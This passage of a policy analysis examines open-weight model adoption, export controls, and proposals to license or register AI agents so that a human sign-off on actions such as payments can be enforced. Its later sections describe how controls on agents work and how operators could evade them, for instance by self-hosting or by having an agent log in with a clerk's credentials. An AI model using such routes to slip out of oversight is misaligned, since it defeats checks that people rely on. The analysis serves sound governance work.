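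In September 2026, BNP also signed a five-year agreement to use Google's cloud and its closed Gemini models. CNA's *BNP Paribas to keep sensitive data off public cloud despite Google deal* quotes the bank's chief information officer, Marc Camus, as saying it will keep its own infrastructure. The bank will keep highly confidential data, such as medical records from its insurance business, off the public cloud. It named invoice processing as a less sensitive job it might give to Google's technology. So a bank with three data centres of its own is willing to send Google the kind of work that the wholesaler might run privately.

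BNP's volume is also small for a company of its size, at about 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 words, per user per day. Fifteen agents each using 100 million tokens a day, the heavy workload used earlier to estimate daily costs, would match the bank's whole total. BNP's investment arm uses its internal models mainly to answer questions from staff, summarise research and help programmers, according to LeMagIT's *Gen AI : la stratégie « 1 +5 » de BNP Paribas CIB*. A person reads most of this output before acting, and a limit on delegation would not cover that kind of use.

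Hosting companies handle far larger volumes. Fireworks processes 40 trillion tokens a day, nearly 900 times AT&T's total and more than 26,000 times BNP's.

### Why firms choose open-weight models

The most common reason is cost. Markus also told the Wall Street Journal that AT&T had saved 80% to 90% in some applications by replacing closed models with open ones. Holmes reports in *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills* that the company plans to keep its employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI models flat for years. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that Uber cut its cost per request by 34%, partly by using open-weight models, but that it uses them through hosting services.

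Many firms also want to keep control of their data. OpenAI and Anthropic say they do not train models on business customers' data, but some companies want more than a promise. Infostart reports that Digital Realty, a data-centre operator, built its own chat tool on open-weight models and never puts customer data into outside closed models. This concern does favour self-hosting, because a firm that uses a hosted open-weight model still sends its data to a provider. But a firm that distrusts only the developers of closed models can use a host it trusts, or rent machines.

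Some firms want to tune a model on their own data. AT&T made OTel because it found that general models had too little knowledge of telecommunications. Tuning requires access to the weights, but the firm does not have to own the machines. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports Fireworks' claim that over 95% of its traffic comes from models its customers have specialised on their own data.

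In June 2026, firms gained another reason to run models themselves. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and a US export-control order took effect on 12 June. According to Dawn, the government had told Anthropic to block non-Americans from using Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. Screening every user was too complicated, so Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Soon afterwards, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve each customer for its newest model, GPT-5.6. The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day.

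European banks were already worried about access before the June order. CNA's *BNP Paribas steps up Mistral partnership to bolster rapid AI defences* reports that in May Camus described "a lot of noise" over which banks could use Anthropic's earlier Mythos model. After the order, Dawn quoted two start-up founders. One said that depending on a specific closed model makes a product much less reliable, and the other said that the episode had made open models look like an alternative.

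It is hard to tell how many firms changed models because of the order. On Vercel's gateway, the open-weight share was already rising before June, and it rose fastest in August, after Fable 5 had come back. Most of June's growth went to DeepSeek's cheap models, which are poor substitutes for Anthropic's most expensive one. When Fable 5 returned, its traffic quickly recovered to its earlier level. Nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it, but few teams had had time to try it in the four days it was available before the order, so the high share of new teams is weak evidence that the first customers had left for good.

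A firm that fears another such order can move an open-weight model to another host, perhaps in a different country, so it may not need its own machines. Self-hosting protects it against a broader order that covers all hosts, or a government that also restricts cloud services.

### Does cost push firms to buy their own machines?

A firm can save money with open-weight models in two steps, first by switching from a closed model to a hosted open-weight one and then by moving the open-weight model to its own machines. The table assumes that a closed model costs $5 per million tokens and a hosted open-weight model costs $0.50. It applies these prices to BNP, AT&T and the furniture wholesaler, assuming that the wholesaler handles 200 invoices a day at 50,000 tokens each. The tenfold price difference roughly matches Vercel's data for June, but by July open-weight prices had risen to about a seventh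 of those of the leading closed models.

| Firm | Tokens a day | Yearly cost at $5 per million | Yearly cost at $0.50 per million | Saved by changing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture wholesaler | 10 million | $18,250 | $1,825 | $16,425 |
| BNP Paribas | 1.5 billion | $2.7 million | $274,000 | $2.5 million |
| AT&T | 45 billion | $82 million | $8.2 million | $74 million |

At BNP's volume, changing the model saves about $2.5 million a year. The remaining bill is $274,000 a year, so self-hosting could save at most that much. But the bank would have to buy, house and power servers, and hire people to look after them. Two engineers at an assumed $150,000 a year each would already cost more than the hosted model. AT&T has thirty times the volume, so it could spend up to $8.2 million a year on its own machines before self-hosting cost more than the hosted model. Self-hosting could well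 save AT&T money.

Real prices vary widely. The AI Security Institute's estimates for runs of 100 million tokens, scaled up to 1.5 billion tokens a day, give about $465,000 a year for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $252,000 for GLM-5.2 and $6,500 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are lower than the figures in the table, probably because agents reread the same text many times and providers charge less for text that a model has already processed. If BNP replaced Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, it would save about $213,000 a year and still pay about $252,000. Self-hosting would therefore matter more relative to the choice of model, but it still could not save more than about $250,000 a year.

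The result also depends on how busy the machines are. If a firm's staff use AI for ten hours a day on weekdays, its servers work for 50 of the 168 hours in a week and sit idle for the other 70%. Each token then costs more than three times as much as it would on a server that ran constantly. A hosting company can fill the quiet hours with work from customers in other time zones. Agents could reduce this disadvantage for firms with their own machines, because they can work through the night.

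BNP's account seems to contradict this calculation. Pascal Guerineau, one of the bank's technical architects, said running its own AI costs less in total than staying in the cloud. He also said the costs are hard to evaluate consistently, because the bank has to include years of server costs, data centres and network staff. TechTarget reports no figure. The bank may have been comparing its machines with rented GPUs or closed models rather than with the cheapest hosted open-weight model. The low prices in Vercel's data come from Chinese developers, and a European bank is unlikely to send them customer data. If the only hosts it can accept charge several times more, self-hosting becomes easier to justify.

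Other large firms are also unsure of the savings. The defence company Northrop Grumman runs its own GPUs and expects them to prove cheaper as its agents use more tokens, but its head of infrastructure automation told the same conference that "we haven't done the math yet".

Cost explains the move to open-weight models much better than it explains self-hosting, except at very large volumes. Constellation Research likewise expects businesses to adopt open-weight models faster than self-hosting. According to TechTarget, BNP's main motives for self-hosting were control over its infrastructure and independence from foreign suppliers.

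### What holds firms back

A firm that runs its own model takes over work that a provider used to do. Guerineau said BNP's engineers struggled to decide how large to make their groups of servers, and the bank is still building a way to share GPUs between them. BNP has specialists for this work, whereas the wholesaler might have one person who looks after all its computers.

Developers in SlashData's survey rarely cited the performance of open models as a difficulty. They complained more about deploying models, keeping them up to date, and managing the infrastructure and its costs. Mozilla's own report on open-source AI similarly finds that businesses still prefer closed models because open ones are harder to deploy, support and govern, according to *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026). Many firms also still want the best closed models for difficult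 work.

Security can count for or against self-hosting. The data stay inside the firm, but its staff must protect the servers and check downloaded files for malware. Harman Kaur, chief technology officer of the security company Tanium, told Kulp that her firm was still deciding what governance open models would need. She was also unsure whether to offer customers Chinese models, even though they tend to perform better. Markus told the New York Times, in the article The Indian Express carried, that AT&T studies Chinese models but does not use them.

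All of these firms made their choices without a general limit on delegation, and such a limit would change the costs they weigh. A gaming card and its electricity cost about $1,800 a year, roughly the same as the hosted open-weight model in the table, so the wholesaler has little reason to buy the card today. If providers had to enforce a human sign-off on every payment, the wholesaler would instead compare the cost of running its own agent with the cost of a clerk's time. Because $1,800 is far less than a clerk's salary, it would then have a strong reason to buy the card, provided it could find someone to keep the agent running.

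## Why do governments promote open weights, and could they cut off the supply?

If a limit on delegation gave the wholesaler a reason to buy its own machine, a government could still try to ensure the wholesaler had no good model to run on it. The government would have to stop developers from publishing capable weights and get other governments to do the same. For most of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the governments with the most influence over developers encouraged open release instead. Washington and Beijing then began to consider restrictions, for reasons that had little to do with delegation.

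### What governments gain

Open weights are a cheap way to win users abroad, and China has made the most use of them. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reports that President Xi Jinping opened a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 by urging countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. A day earlier, 29 countries had founded a World AI Cooperation Organization based in the city. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, find offers of help to developing countries in China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and its State Council's 2025 "AI+" action plan. They also cite a Chinese law professor, Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too.

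An article in Lawfare compares this with China's earlier sales of subsidised telecoms equipment. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain a strong position in its own network. Open weights probably create less dependence than a telephone network, because a country can keep running a copy it has already downloaded and needs the supplier mainly for the next model.

Countries that receive open weights want independence from foreign providers. A provider can cut off a foreign customer, and its government can order it to, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. Ministries, banks and armies that hold the weights can run a model offline and adapt it to classified data. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the language-model projects, 40 disclose how they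 built their models: 17 started from scratch, 19 started from an existing open-weight model, and 4 did both. More than half of these 40 therefore rely on weights that someone else chose to publish.

European governments also worry about depending on Chinese models. *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), warns that adopting Chinese open-weight models uncritically would replace one dependency with another.

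Open release also helps industry at home. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States, according to Cheung and Wang. Publishing weights lets outside developers improve Chinese models for free, and lets Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to those models. A director at Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, said Americans would not trust a Chinese company's hosted service, so it had to publish its models to enter the American market.

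The American case is partly a response to this. America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, encourages open-weight models and leaves each developer to decide whether to release one. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that Washington sees geostrategic value in advanced open models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* points to a domestic benefit too, arguing that competition between hosts pushes prices down towards the cost of computing.

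These policies make some limits on delegation awkward for the governments that promote open weights. China can hardly promise foreign ministries a model that nobody can switch off and also require the model to check with Beijing before it makes a payment. Similarly, a rule making developers responsible for what strangers do with downloaded weights would be hard to reconcile with the American plan. But neither policy stops a government from telling its own firms how to use AI. China promotes open weights while imposing strict content controls on its AI industry, and it could require a Chinese wholesaler to keep a clerk involved in its AI agent's decisions without withdrawing any models.

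### The American argument over Chinese models

Until 2026, American export rules did not restrict published model weights. The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted any model whose weights were already public. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. Cheung and Wang conclude that the US government has no legal tool to control published weights.

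Some politicians wanted to go further. After DeepSeek's rise in early 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban the import and export of all AI models between the United States and China, including open ones, according to Just Security. The idea gained ground in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. By then, Cheung and Wang report, people in Washington were discussing bans on open-weight models by country of origin and labels showing where a model came from.

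Supporters of restrictions point to security. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites tests by CAISI in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. CNAS also says that Chinese developers smuggle American-designed chips, train on the outputs of American models, and take business from American open-source developers. A ban could address those complaints, but none of them is about a firm using an agent to pay its bills.

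Technology companies replied that month with a public letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It argues that open weights encourage competition and let customers keep control of their data, but concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* reports that nearly 150 companies backed the letter, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. OpenAI signed a few days late, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. The letter also defends distillation, although OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

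Many of the signatories would profit from open release. Hindustan Times points out that Nvidia sells more chips when many companies run models than when a few laboratories do. The letter, a copy of which Microsoft (2026) posted in August, says that American leadership depends on an open ecosystem "that diffuses into every sector". Companies with that aim are likely to oppose a general limit on delegation as well as a ban on weights, since both would slow that diffusion.

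Anthropic did not sign the letter. According to Hindustan Times, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a ban and calls unrestricted models a public good, but he wants controls on chips, mandatory safety tests and action against distillation. The newspaper objects that these remedies favour companies that already own a lot of computing power, including Anthropic. Amodei's interest in the outcome does not make the remedies wrong. His position is also closer to the letter's than the missing signature suggests, since neither supports keeping open-weight models from ordinary businesses.

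A ban on Chinese models would do little to enforce a limit on delegation. A wholesaler that obeyed the ban would lose about three months of progress, but it could still run an American model without a provider. If it ran the model on a gaming card, it might lose less, because Google and OpenAI also publish small models.

### China's draft export controls

China supplies most of the best open-weight models, so Chinese restrictions could matter more than American ones. According to CNAS (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026 to discuss foreign access to their most advanced models, and the options went as far as barring public release. On 16 October, the ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of exports that are banned or require a licence.

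A developer would need a licence to export a model's weights, source code or architecture if the model met any one of three conditions, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) examines in detail:

- **Training computation:** at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. No released Chinese model was estimated to have reached this by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
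- **Size:** at least two trillion weights. Four Chinese models qualified, including Kimi K3, and none of DeepSeek's or Z.ai's did.
- **Ranking:** a place in the world's top ten for overall performance, a specialised ability, volume of use, safety, training efficiency or something similar. The draft names no ranking body.

The conditions on training computation and size would have almost no effect on the models people run at home. A model with two trillion weights would fill 32 gaming cards even at 4 bits per weight, and the models that fit on one card are less than a fiftieth of that size. ChinaTalk notes that the ranking condition could reach weaker models if they are popular enough, so a small model with many users might need a licence. A developer could also avoid the size condition by building a model slightly below the threshold.

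How the model reaches its foreign user matters as much as its size. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and the ministry's answers to journalists, reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), describe the following treatment for a model that meets one of the conditions.

| How the model reaches a user abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
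| Online access through a website, an app or another company's software | Outside the controls |
| A light version that runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Weights that the developer has already published | Outside the controls |
| New weights that the developer publishes openly | Automatic licence |
| New model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
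| New model that the developer installs on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

The ministry says automatic licences would be granted more or less on filing. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, finds it unclear what that would mean in practice. He thinks the paperwork could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud companies.

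The draft would also require developers to get a licence to export agent technology for planning tasks, using tools and coordinating several agents, if it performed above certain levels. The ministry says that one purpose of the AI controls is to keep AI under human control, which sounds close to the case for limiting delegation. However, the licence would apply only to exports, so a firm inside China could still use the same agent to replace any number of clerks.

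Public comments closed on 15 November. Two days later, the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the changes as a draft in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), and on 20 November Akin called the scope of the controls unsettled. But one part has been in force since 16 October, and it requires exporters of any listed technology to register before they transfer it or license it abroad. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account linked to Chinese state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing.

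Observers disagree about how much this changes. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October commentary from CNAS, points to signs of a shift away from Beijing's long support for open models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, but is not doing so. The evidence so far fits Thorbecke's reading better, since two leading developers had completed registration within a week and the draft provides for automatic licences for open release. However, a government that receives a filing before each release could still start refusing some releases. ChinaTalk suggests that officials are using the registrations to learn what companies export before settling the final rules.

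The wait also gives a company with a very large model nearly ready an incentive to publish the weights early, because weights made public before the rules take effect would stay outside them.

### Published copies and future releases

All these measures apply to future transfers, because a government can do little about weights that are already public. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that withdrawing a published model would have no practical effect because copies would remain online.

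The weights are an ordinary file. Each download produces a complete copy, which works without contacting the developer and never expires. A model small enough for a gaming card also fits on a cheap memory stick. People also publish altered versions under new names, and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, has more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen. If Alibaba deleted every Qwen model it had posted, the downloaded copies and derived models would remain.

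A government could order websites to remove a model and cloud companies to stop hosting it. That would make the model harder to find and probably deter most firms that had not yet downloaded it, but it would not affect firms that already had a copy on their own disks. To remove those copies, the authorities would have to ban possession, search private computers, and recognise the model even after somebody had renamed it, rounded its weights or trained it further.

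Stopping new releases is much more feasible. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, governments know who they are, and a developer cannot publish weights in secret. But all the relevant governments would have to act. If China stopped releases and the United States did not, users would move to American models. Developers in France and South Korea also publish weights.

### What a freeze would achieve

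If every government halted new open-weight releases while closed models kept improving at the present rate, the best open-weight models would go from about three months behind closed models to 15 months behind after one year and 27 after two. Models that run on gaming graphics cards would probably be 18 to 24 months behind after one year.

None of this would take away an agent that already works. A published model that can match invoices against delivery records today can still do so in 2030. A freeze would mainly affect work that open-weight models cannot yet do reliably, such as long software projects or tasks that require judgement over several days. That work would stay with closed providers, which can see at least part of what an agent does.

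A freeze would also reduce the reward for evading the limit. Today a wholesaler that runs its own agent uses a model a few months behind the best and avoids the cost of a human check. After two years of frozen releases, its choice would be between an old model without a human check and a much better model with one. The old model would still be cheaper for simple work, but on harder work the firm that obeyed the limit might have the advantage. That would ease the pressure on honest competitors that Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

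Users could still improve the frozen models by training them on the outputs of newer closed models or by putting better software around them. Hardware would also improve, so people could run larger models that developers published before the freeze, which would make up for some of the missing releases. The Atlantic Council describes laptops with up to 128 GB of memory, due on sale in autumn 2026, that can run models of about 120 billion weights, which are too large for a gaming card.

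A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is already a partial test of slower supply. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and it formally cancelled the Diffusion Framework (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports a source's view that the rule could push Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which had been due in November, into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said that the company's major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing.

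A developer's newest model is on average three months old if releases are six months apart, and six months old if they are a year apart. Even in the severe case for Moonshot, slower releases alone would therefore add only about three months to its average lag, though any loss of quality would add more. The rule also cannot explain all of Z.ai's delay, because GLM-5.5 was already late when the rule had barely taken effect, and some existing data-centre operators have until February 2027 to obtain permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but thinks a move to Chinese chips could leave the industry less exposed to such controls later.

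The rule is consistent with Khawam's (2026) argument in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. He holds that because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, export controls can reduce the risks only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. One chokepoint is the computing power used for training. Controls on it take effect before the weights exist, and they affect private users only through the quality of the next model.

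### Who should decide what gets released?

Few people in this debate want a complete freeze. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes tiered release, in which a model's openness would depend on a rigorous assessment of its risks. Developers could publish a model freely if they showed it was safe enough, but would have to restrict access to a more dangerous one.

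Chinese scholars have proposed something similar. Cheung and Wang describe a three-level scheme from Chen Bing of Nankai University. Developers would only have to file paperwork before publishing basic models. Frontier models would need a security assessment and an export licence, and models relevant to national security would in principle stay closed. The Manhattan Institute proposes that US laboratories receive protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

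Tiered release suits dangers that an evaluator can find in a single model, such as help with a biological weapon, but not the cumulative harm from widespread delegation. An evaluator could block the release of all models above some level of general ability. That would slow delegation, along with every other use of those models, but it would conflict with the aim of the Manhattan Institute's version, which is to put more capable weights into circulation.

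In the United States, a licence to publish weights might also be unconstitutional. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. The Supreme Court has long distrusted laws that require official permission to publish. In 1965 it struck down Maryland's film licensing system, partly because the state did not guarantee a prompt decision by a judge when the censors refused a film. A licensing office for weights would probably need short deadlines and quick appeals, and it would have to justify each refusal with evidence about the particular model. It would be hard to defend refusing a licence because a model would make offices too easy to automate. A rule that a person must approve large payments should raise fewer questions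 about speech, because it regulates what a business does with its money.

The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues more generally that favouring closed models over open ones would harm innovation and liberty more than open models harm security. This argument has some force against limits on release, which deprive hospitals and universities of a model to restrain someone else. But a limit on particular uses would still let them download any model they like.

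### Would closing access only hide the risk?

Gomes makes a different objection, that closing access moves the risk to where it is harder to see. Whether this happens depends on which kind of access a government closes and where users go next.

The argument looks most convincing for a ban on hosting published models. Under such a ban, on the prices assumed earlier, the wholesaler could pay $18,250 a year for a closed model or about $1,800 for a gaming card and its electricity. If a small model could do the work, the wholesaler would save about $16,000 a year by choosing the card, which would move its agent from a provider that can see it to a machine that nobody else can see. Since most open-weight use appears to be hosted, many firms would face that choice. Some would pay for the closed model to avoid the trouble of running their own, and large firms such as AT&T, which already avoids Chinese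 models, would probably not risk using a banned one.

A halt to new releases would work more gradually, because everyone could keep the models they already use. As those models aged, firms that wanted something better would have to turn to closed providers, where their agents would be easier to see. Some weights might leak or change hands privately, but an ordinary firm would have little reason to run its accounts on a stolen model when it could buy a better one legally.

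China's draft would push foreign customers toward two ways of avoiding its licences. They could use a Chinese developer's online service, which keeps a provider between the user and the model, or run a light version of the model on their own devices, with no provider involved.

The objection also assumes that someone is monitoring these agents now. No provider can see an agent that runs on the wholesaler's own graphics card, so closing access to new models would not make it any less visible. Gomes's warning therefore applies mainly to firms that still use hosted open-weight models. To keep those firms' agents visible, a government would do better to restrict new releases than to ban hosting of older models.

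## Could the people who run autonomous agents be licensed?

Cutting off new models would leave the wholesaler's invoice agent running on the weights it already has. A licence would instead apply to the wholesaler, which would need official permission to run the agent and could lose that permission. No government appears to require such a licence yet, but lawmakers and researchers have recently proposed several ways to register agents. Most of these proposals rely on someone other than the regulator to check the registration.

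### What a licence would contain

A register only records who runs an agent. A licensing authority can also refuse permission, attach conditions to it and take it away.

The law would have to specify who needs a licence. It could require one for firms whose agents release payments or dismiss staff, but not for firms whose agents only draft emails. The type of action is easier to define than the number of agents, which is a poor trigger because a firm can merge ten agents into one.

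The amount of money moved is easier still to verify, because the bank has a record of it. Suppose the wholesaler's agent pays 200 invoices a day, averaging €400 each. A rule for single payments above €5,000 would catch few of them, and the wholesaler could ask a supplier to split a larger bill. But over 22 working days the agent would pay out €1.76 million, far above a threshold of €100,000 a month. The bank could add up the payments, though it could not tell which ones a clerk had approved.

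A license would probably require a named person responsible for the agent, a log of its actions, and a limit on what it may do without approval. A law could also require insurance, or proof from the chip of what it had run.

Revoking a licence is harder. When a city revokes a taxi licence, the car still drives, but the police can stop it. After an agent licence was revoked, the model, the program and the graphics card would all still work. The revocation would matter only if somebody refused to deal with the agent or an inspector came to check.

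### The registers on offer

The closest proposal to an operator's licence is the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Senator Mark Warner released in June 2026. It covers agents that shop, post and manage accounts for people on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers. These platforms would have to provide an interface for agents, and anyone providing an agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before the agent used that interface. The draft also treats people who run an agent only for themselves as providers, so someone running an agent's model on their own graphics card would have to register too.

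Registration could start with a self-declaration, which the FTC or an approved certification body would evaluate within 180 days. The agent would have to keep real-time records and show them to its user on request. Someone who runs their own agent would therefore be keeping records for themselves. The FTC could remove a provider from the register for failing to meet its duties, and a platform could refuse any agent whose provider had not registered. However, CyberScoop reports that the FTC could not stop platforms from dealing with providers that did not meet the standards.

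Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, and it went to a Senate committee. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not address an agent that controls the user's browser and appears to the platform as the user. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, adds that some of what the draft relies on does not exist yet, including ways for consumers to see what their agents are doing. The bill's purpose is to give people a right to delegate and to stop platforms from shutting out their agents, which is nearly the opposite of limiting delegation.

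Estonia's first plan came closer to limiting delegation. In June 2026, the government said it wanted to give agents an official digital identity with restricted powers, according to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). An agent might be allowed only to view data, draw up a payment or spend up to a set amount. If an agent can draw up a payment but not release it, a person has to release it, so the restriction works as a sign-off rule.

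The bill that followed was narrower. Each person could register one agent and companies could register none, according to ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*, so it would not cover the wholesaler. Cybernetica, which helped build Estonia's digital government, called the bill dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said that registration achieves nothing unless agents can also prove their identity as securely as with an Estonian ID card. No ministry had approved the bill by the deadline, but UA.News' *Estonia criticizes bill on registering AI agents* reports that the government still planned to send it to parliament in early November.

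*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes China's voluntary scheme. A person proves their identity once, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security, and then registers a separate cryptographic key for each agent. The paper concedes that checking the person only once gives weaker protection against people who act as a front for others. A compulsory licence could have the same weakness, since a firm that lost its licence might carry on under an employee's name.

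Existing legal registers cover parties other than the people who run agents. New York's new portal is for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must register by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires providers to register certain high-risk systems, but paying furniture suppliers is not on the high-risk list. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects that the EU register does not tie a system's later conduct to its entry and probably leaves out most agents.

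### Checks that need a provider or a cloud company

A regulator that issued licences would need a way to check that operators kept to the conditions. Ansari's taxonomy has twenty controls on inference, with six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. A control counts among the fifteen even if providers use the technology only for billing. Of the other five, two need some integration work, two need research, and one, which measures the energy and cost of each request, is speculative.

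Several of the fifteen match the conditions of a licence, but they work very differently without a provider.

| Licence condition | Matching control in Ansari's taxonomy | With a provider | On the operator's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named responsible person | Account identity and request tracing | The provider identifies the customer | The operator declares a name |
| Log of actions | Usage records and signed tool calls | The provider keeps usage records and can sign tool calls | The operator's program writes the log and can alter it |
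| Limit on actions | Action permissions | The provider can block some tool calls | The operator sets and can remove the limit |
| Cap on volume | Rate limits | The provider slows or refuses requests | The hardware sets the only cap |
| Revocation | Off-switch | The provider suspends the account | The agent keeps running |

Ansari also rated how well each of the twenty controls would hold up against different opponents. He rated nine adequate against a company with few resources that deploys a model. Against a state that deploys one, he rated none adequate and seventeen plainly inadequate, because a state can run models on its own infrastructure, away from the platform that applies the controls. But a small model needs only a gaming graphics card, so a wholesaler with sixty staff could do much the same.

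The ratings have other weaknesses. Ansari assigned them himself, and a second rater checked only seven of the twenty readiness ratings. The two raters agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. Nobody rechecked the ratings against opponents, and Ansari searched the providers' documentation by keyword rather than reading it in full. Better checking might change a few ratings, but they still would not cover privately run agents.

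A wholesaler that rents its machines still has to deal with a cloud company. Egan and Heim, whose proposal Ansari summarises, argue that the US government should require companies that supply computing power for advanced AI development to identify their customers, much as banks identify account holders. A licensing law could extend this by making cloud companies ask for a licence number before renting out a GPU.

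Ansari warns that customer checks are harder for inference than for training. Training customers tend to be large and commit to long jobs, whereas inference involves a huge number of small requests, many of them generated by software. A cloud company that rents out whole machines could avoid some of this difficulty by checking each customer once, at the start of the contract. It could confirm that a customer has a licence, but it would not know whether a customer without one needed it, because the same GPU can render a film or run an invoice agent. The wholesaler could also avoid the check by buying its own GPU.

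### Checks by banks and other counterparties

An agent that pays bills has to deal with a bank, wherever its model runs. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes that each running instance of an AI system have an identifier, much as each aircraft does, so that anyone dealing with the system could look up information about it. Chan and colleagues thought identifiers most worthwhile where AI systems make financial transactions or contact people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) adds that an identifier could link an agent to the sub-agents it creates and to harm it causes on several platforms.

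An agent's identifier may not lead to a responsible person. The technical proposal in *AIP* (2026) allows an identifier to be tied to a web domain or to be just a cryptographic key, which anyone can generate. A licensing system would need identifiers that a trusted body has signed and linked to licence holders. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) says that anyone dealing with an agent should be able to verify on the spot which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority. Companies that sell agents increasingly issue identifiers in their own formats. The US standards agency NIST is working on common formats, but Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* expects its guidelines to be voluntary.

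Suppose the wholesaler has a licence and registers its cryptographic key with its bank. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) explains that a bank needs this step to recognise credentials that the wholesaler passes to its agent. The credential lets the agent release payments of up to €5,000 and prepare larger ones. If the agent submits a payment of €6,200, the bank's software checks the signature and the limit, then holds the money until a clerk approves the payment with her own ID. If the regulator revokes the licence, the bank stops accepting the credential. The bank doesn't need to know which model the wholesaler uses or where it runs.

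*How to Count AIs* (2026) would make these checks compulsory. An agent would have to be registered before it took economically significant actions, and businesses would have to verify its credentials, as banks and hotels verify their customers' identities. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused, and anyone who presented a forged credential could face criminal penalties.

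Now suppose the wholesaler gives the agent the clerk's password. If the agent logs in through a browser, it looks to the bank like the clerk. ERR News reports a similar case, in which one of Estonia's e-residents has Claude deal with the tax authority and manage his bank accounts. He steps in only occasionally, to enter codes in Smart-ID, an app that people use to prove their identity. The agent has to wait for him to enter the codes, but the bank cannot tell whether he read the payment first. If a firm gave its agent control of the phone, the agent would not have to wait for a person.

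Under the plan in *How to Count AIs*, people who act for themselves face no new identity checks. This protects ordinary customers but gives an unlicensed agent a reason to pose as a person. To prevent this, a business would have to make everyone prove that a person is present. A bank could ask for a fingerprint before each payment, but an ordinary website that asked for one would lose visitors. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* likewise expects that counterparties will find it harder to demand identifiers if they deal with people as well as agents.

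Whether firms identify their agents honestly also depends on what they get in return. Warner's bill would give a registered agent access to platforms on fair terms. Under a sign-off rule, the wholesaler would have to pay for a clerk's time if it identified its agent, and the more this cost, the more the wholesaler would save by hiding the agent.

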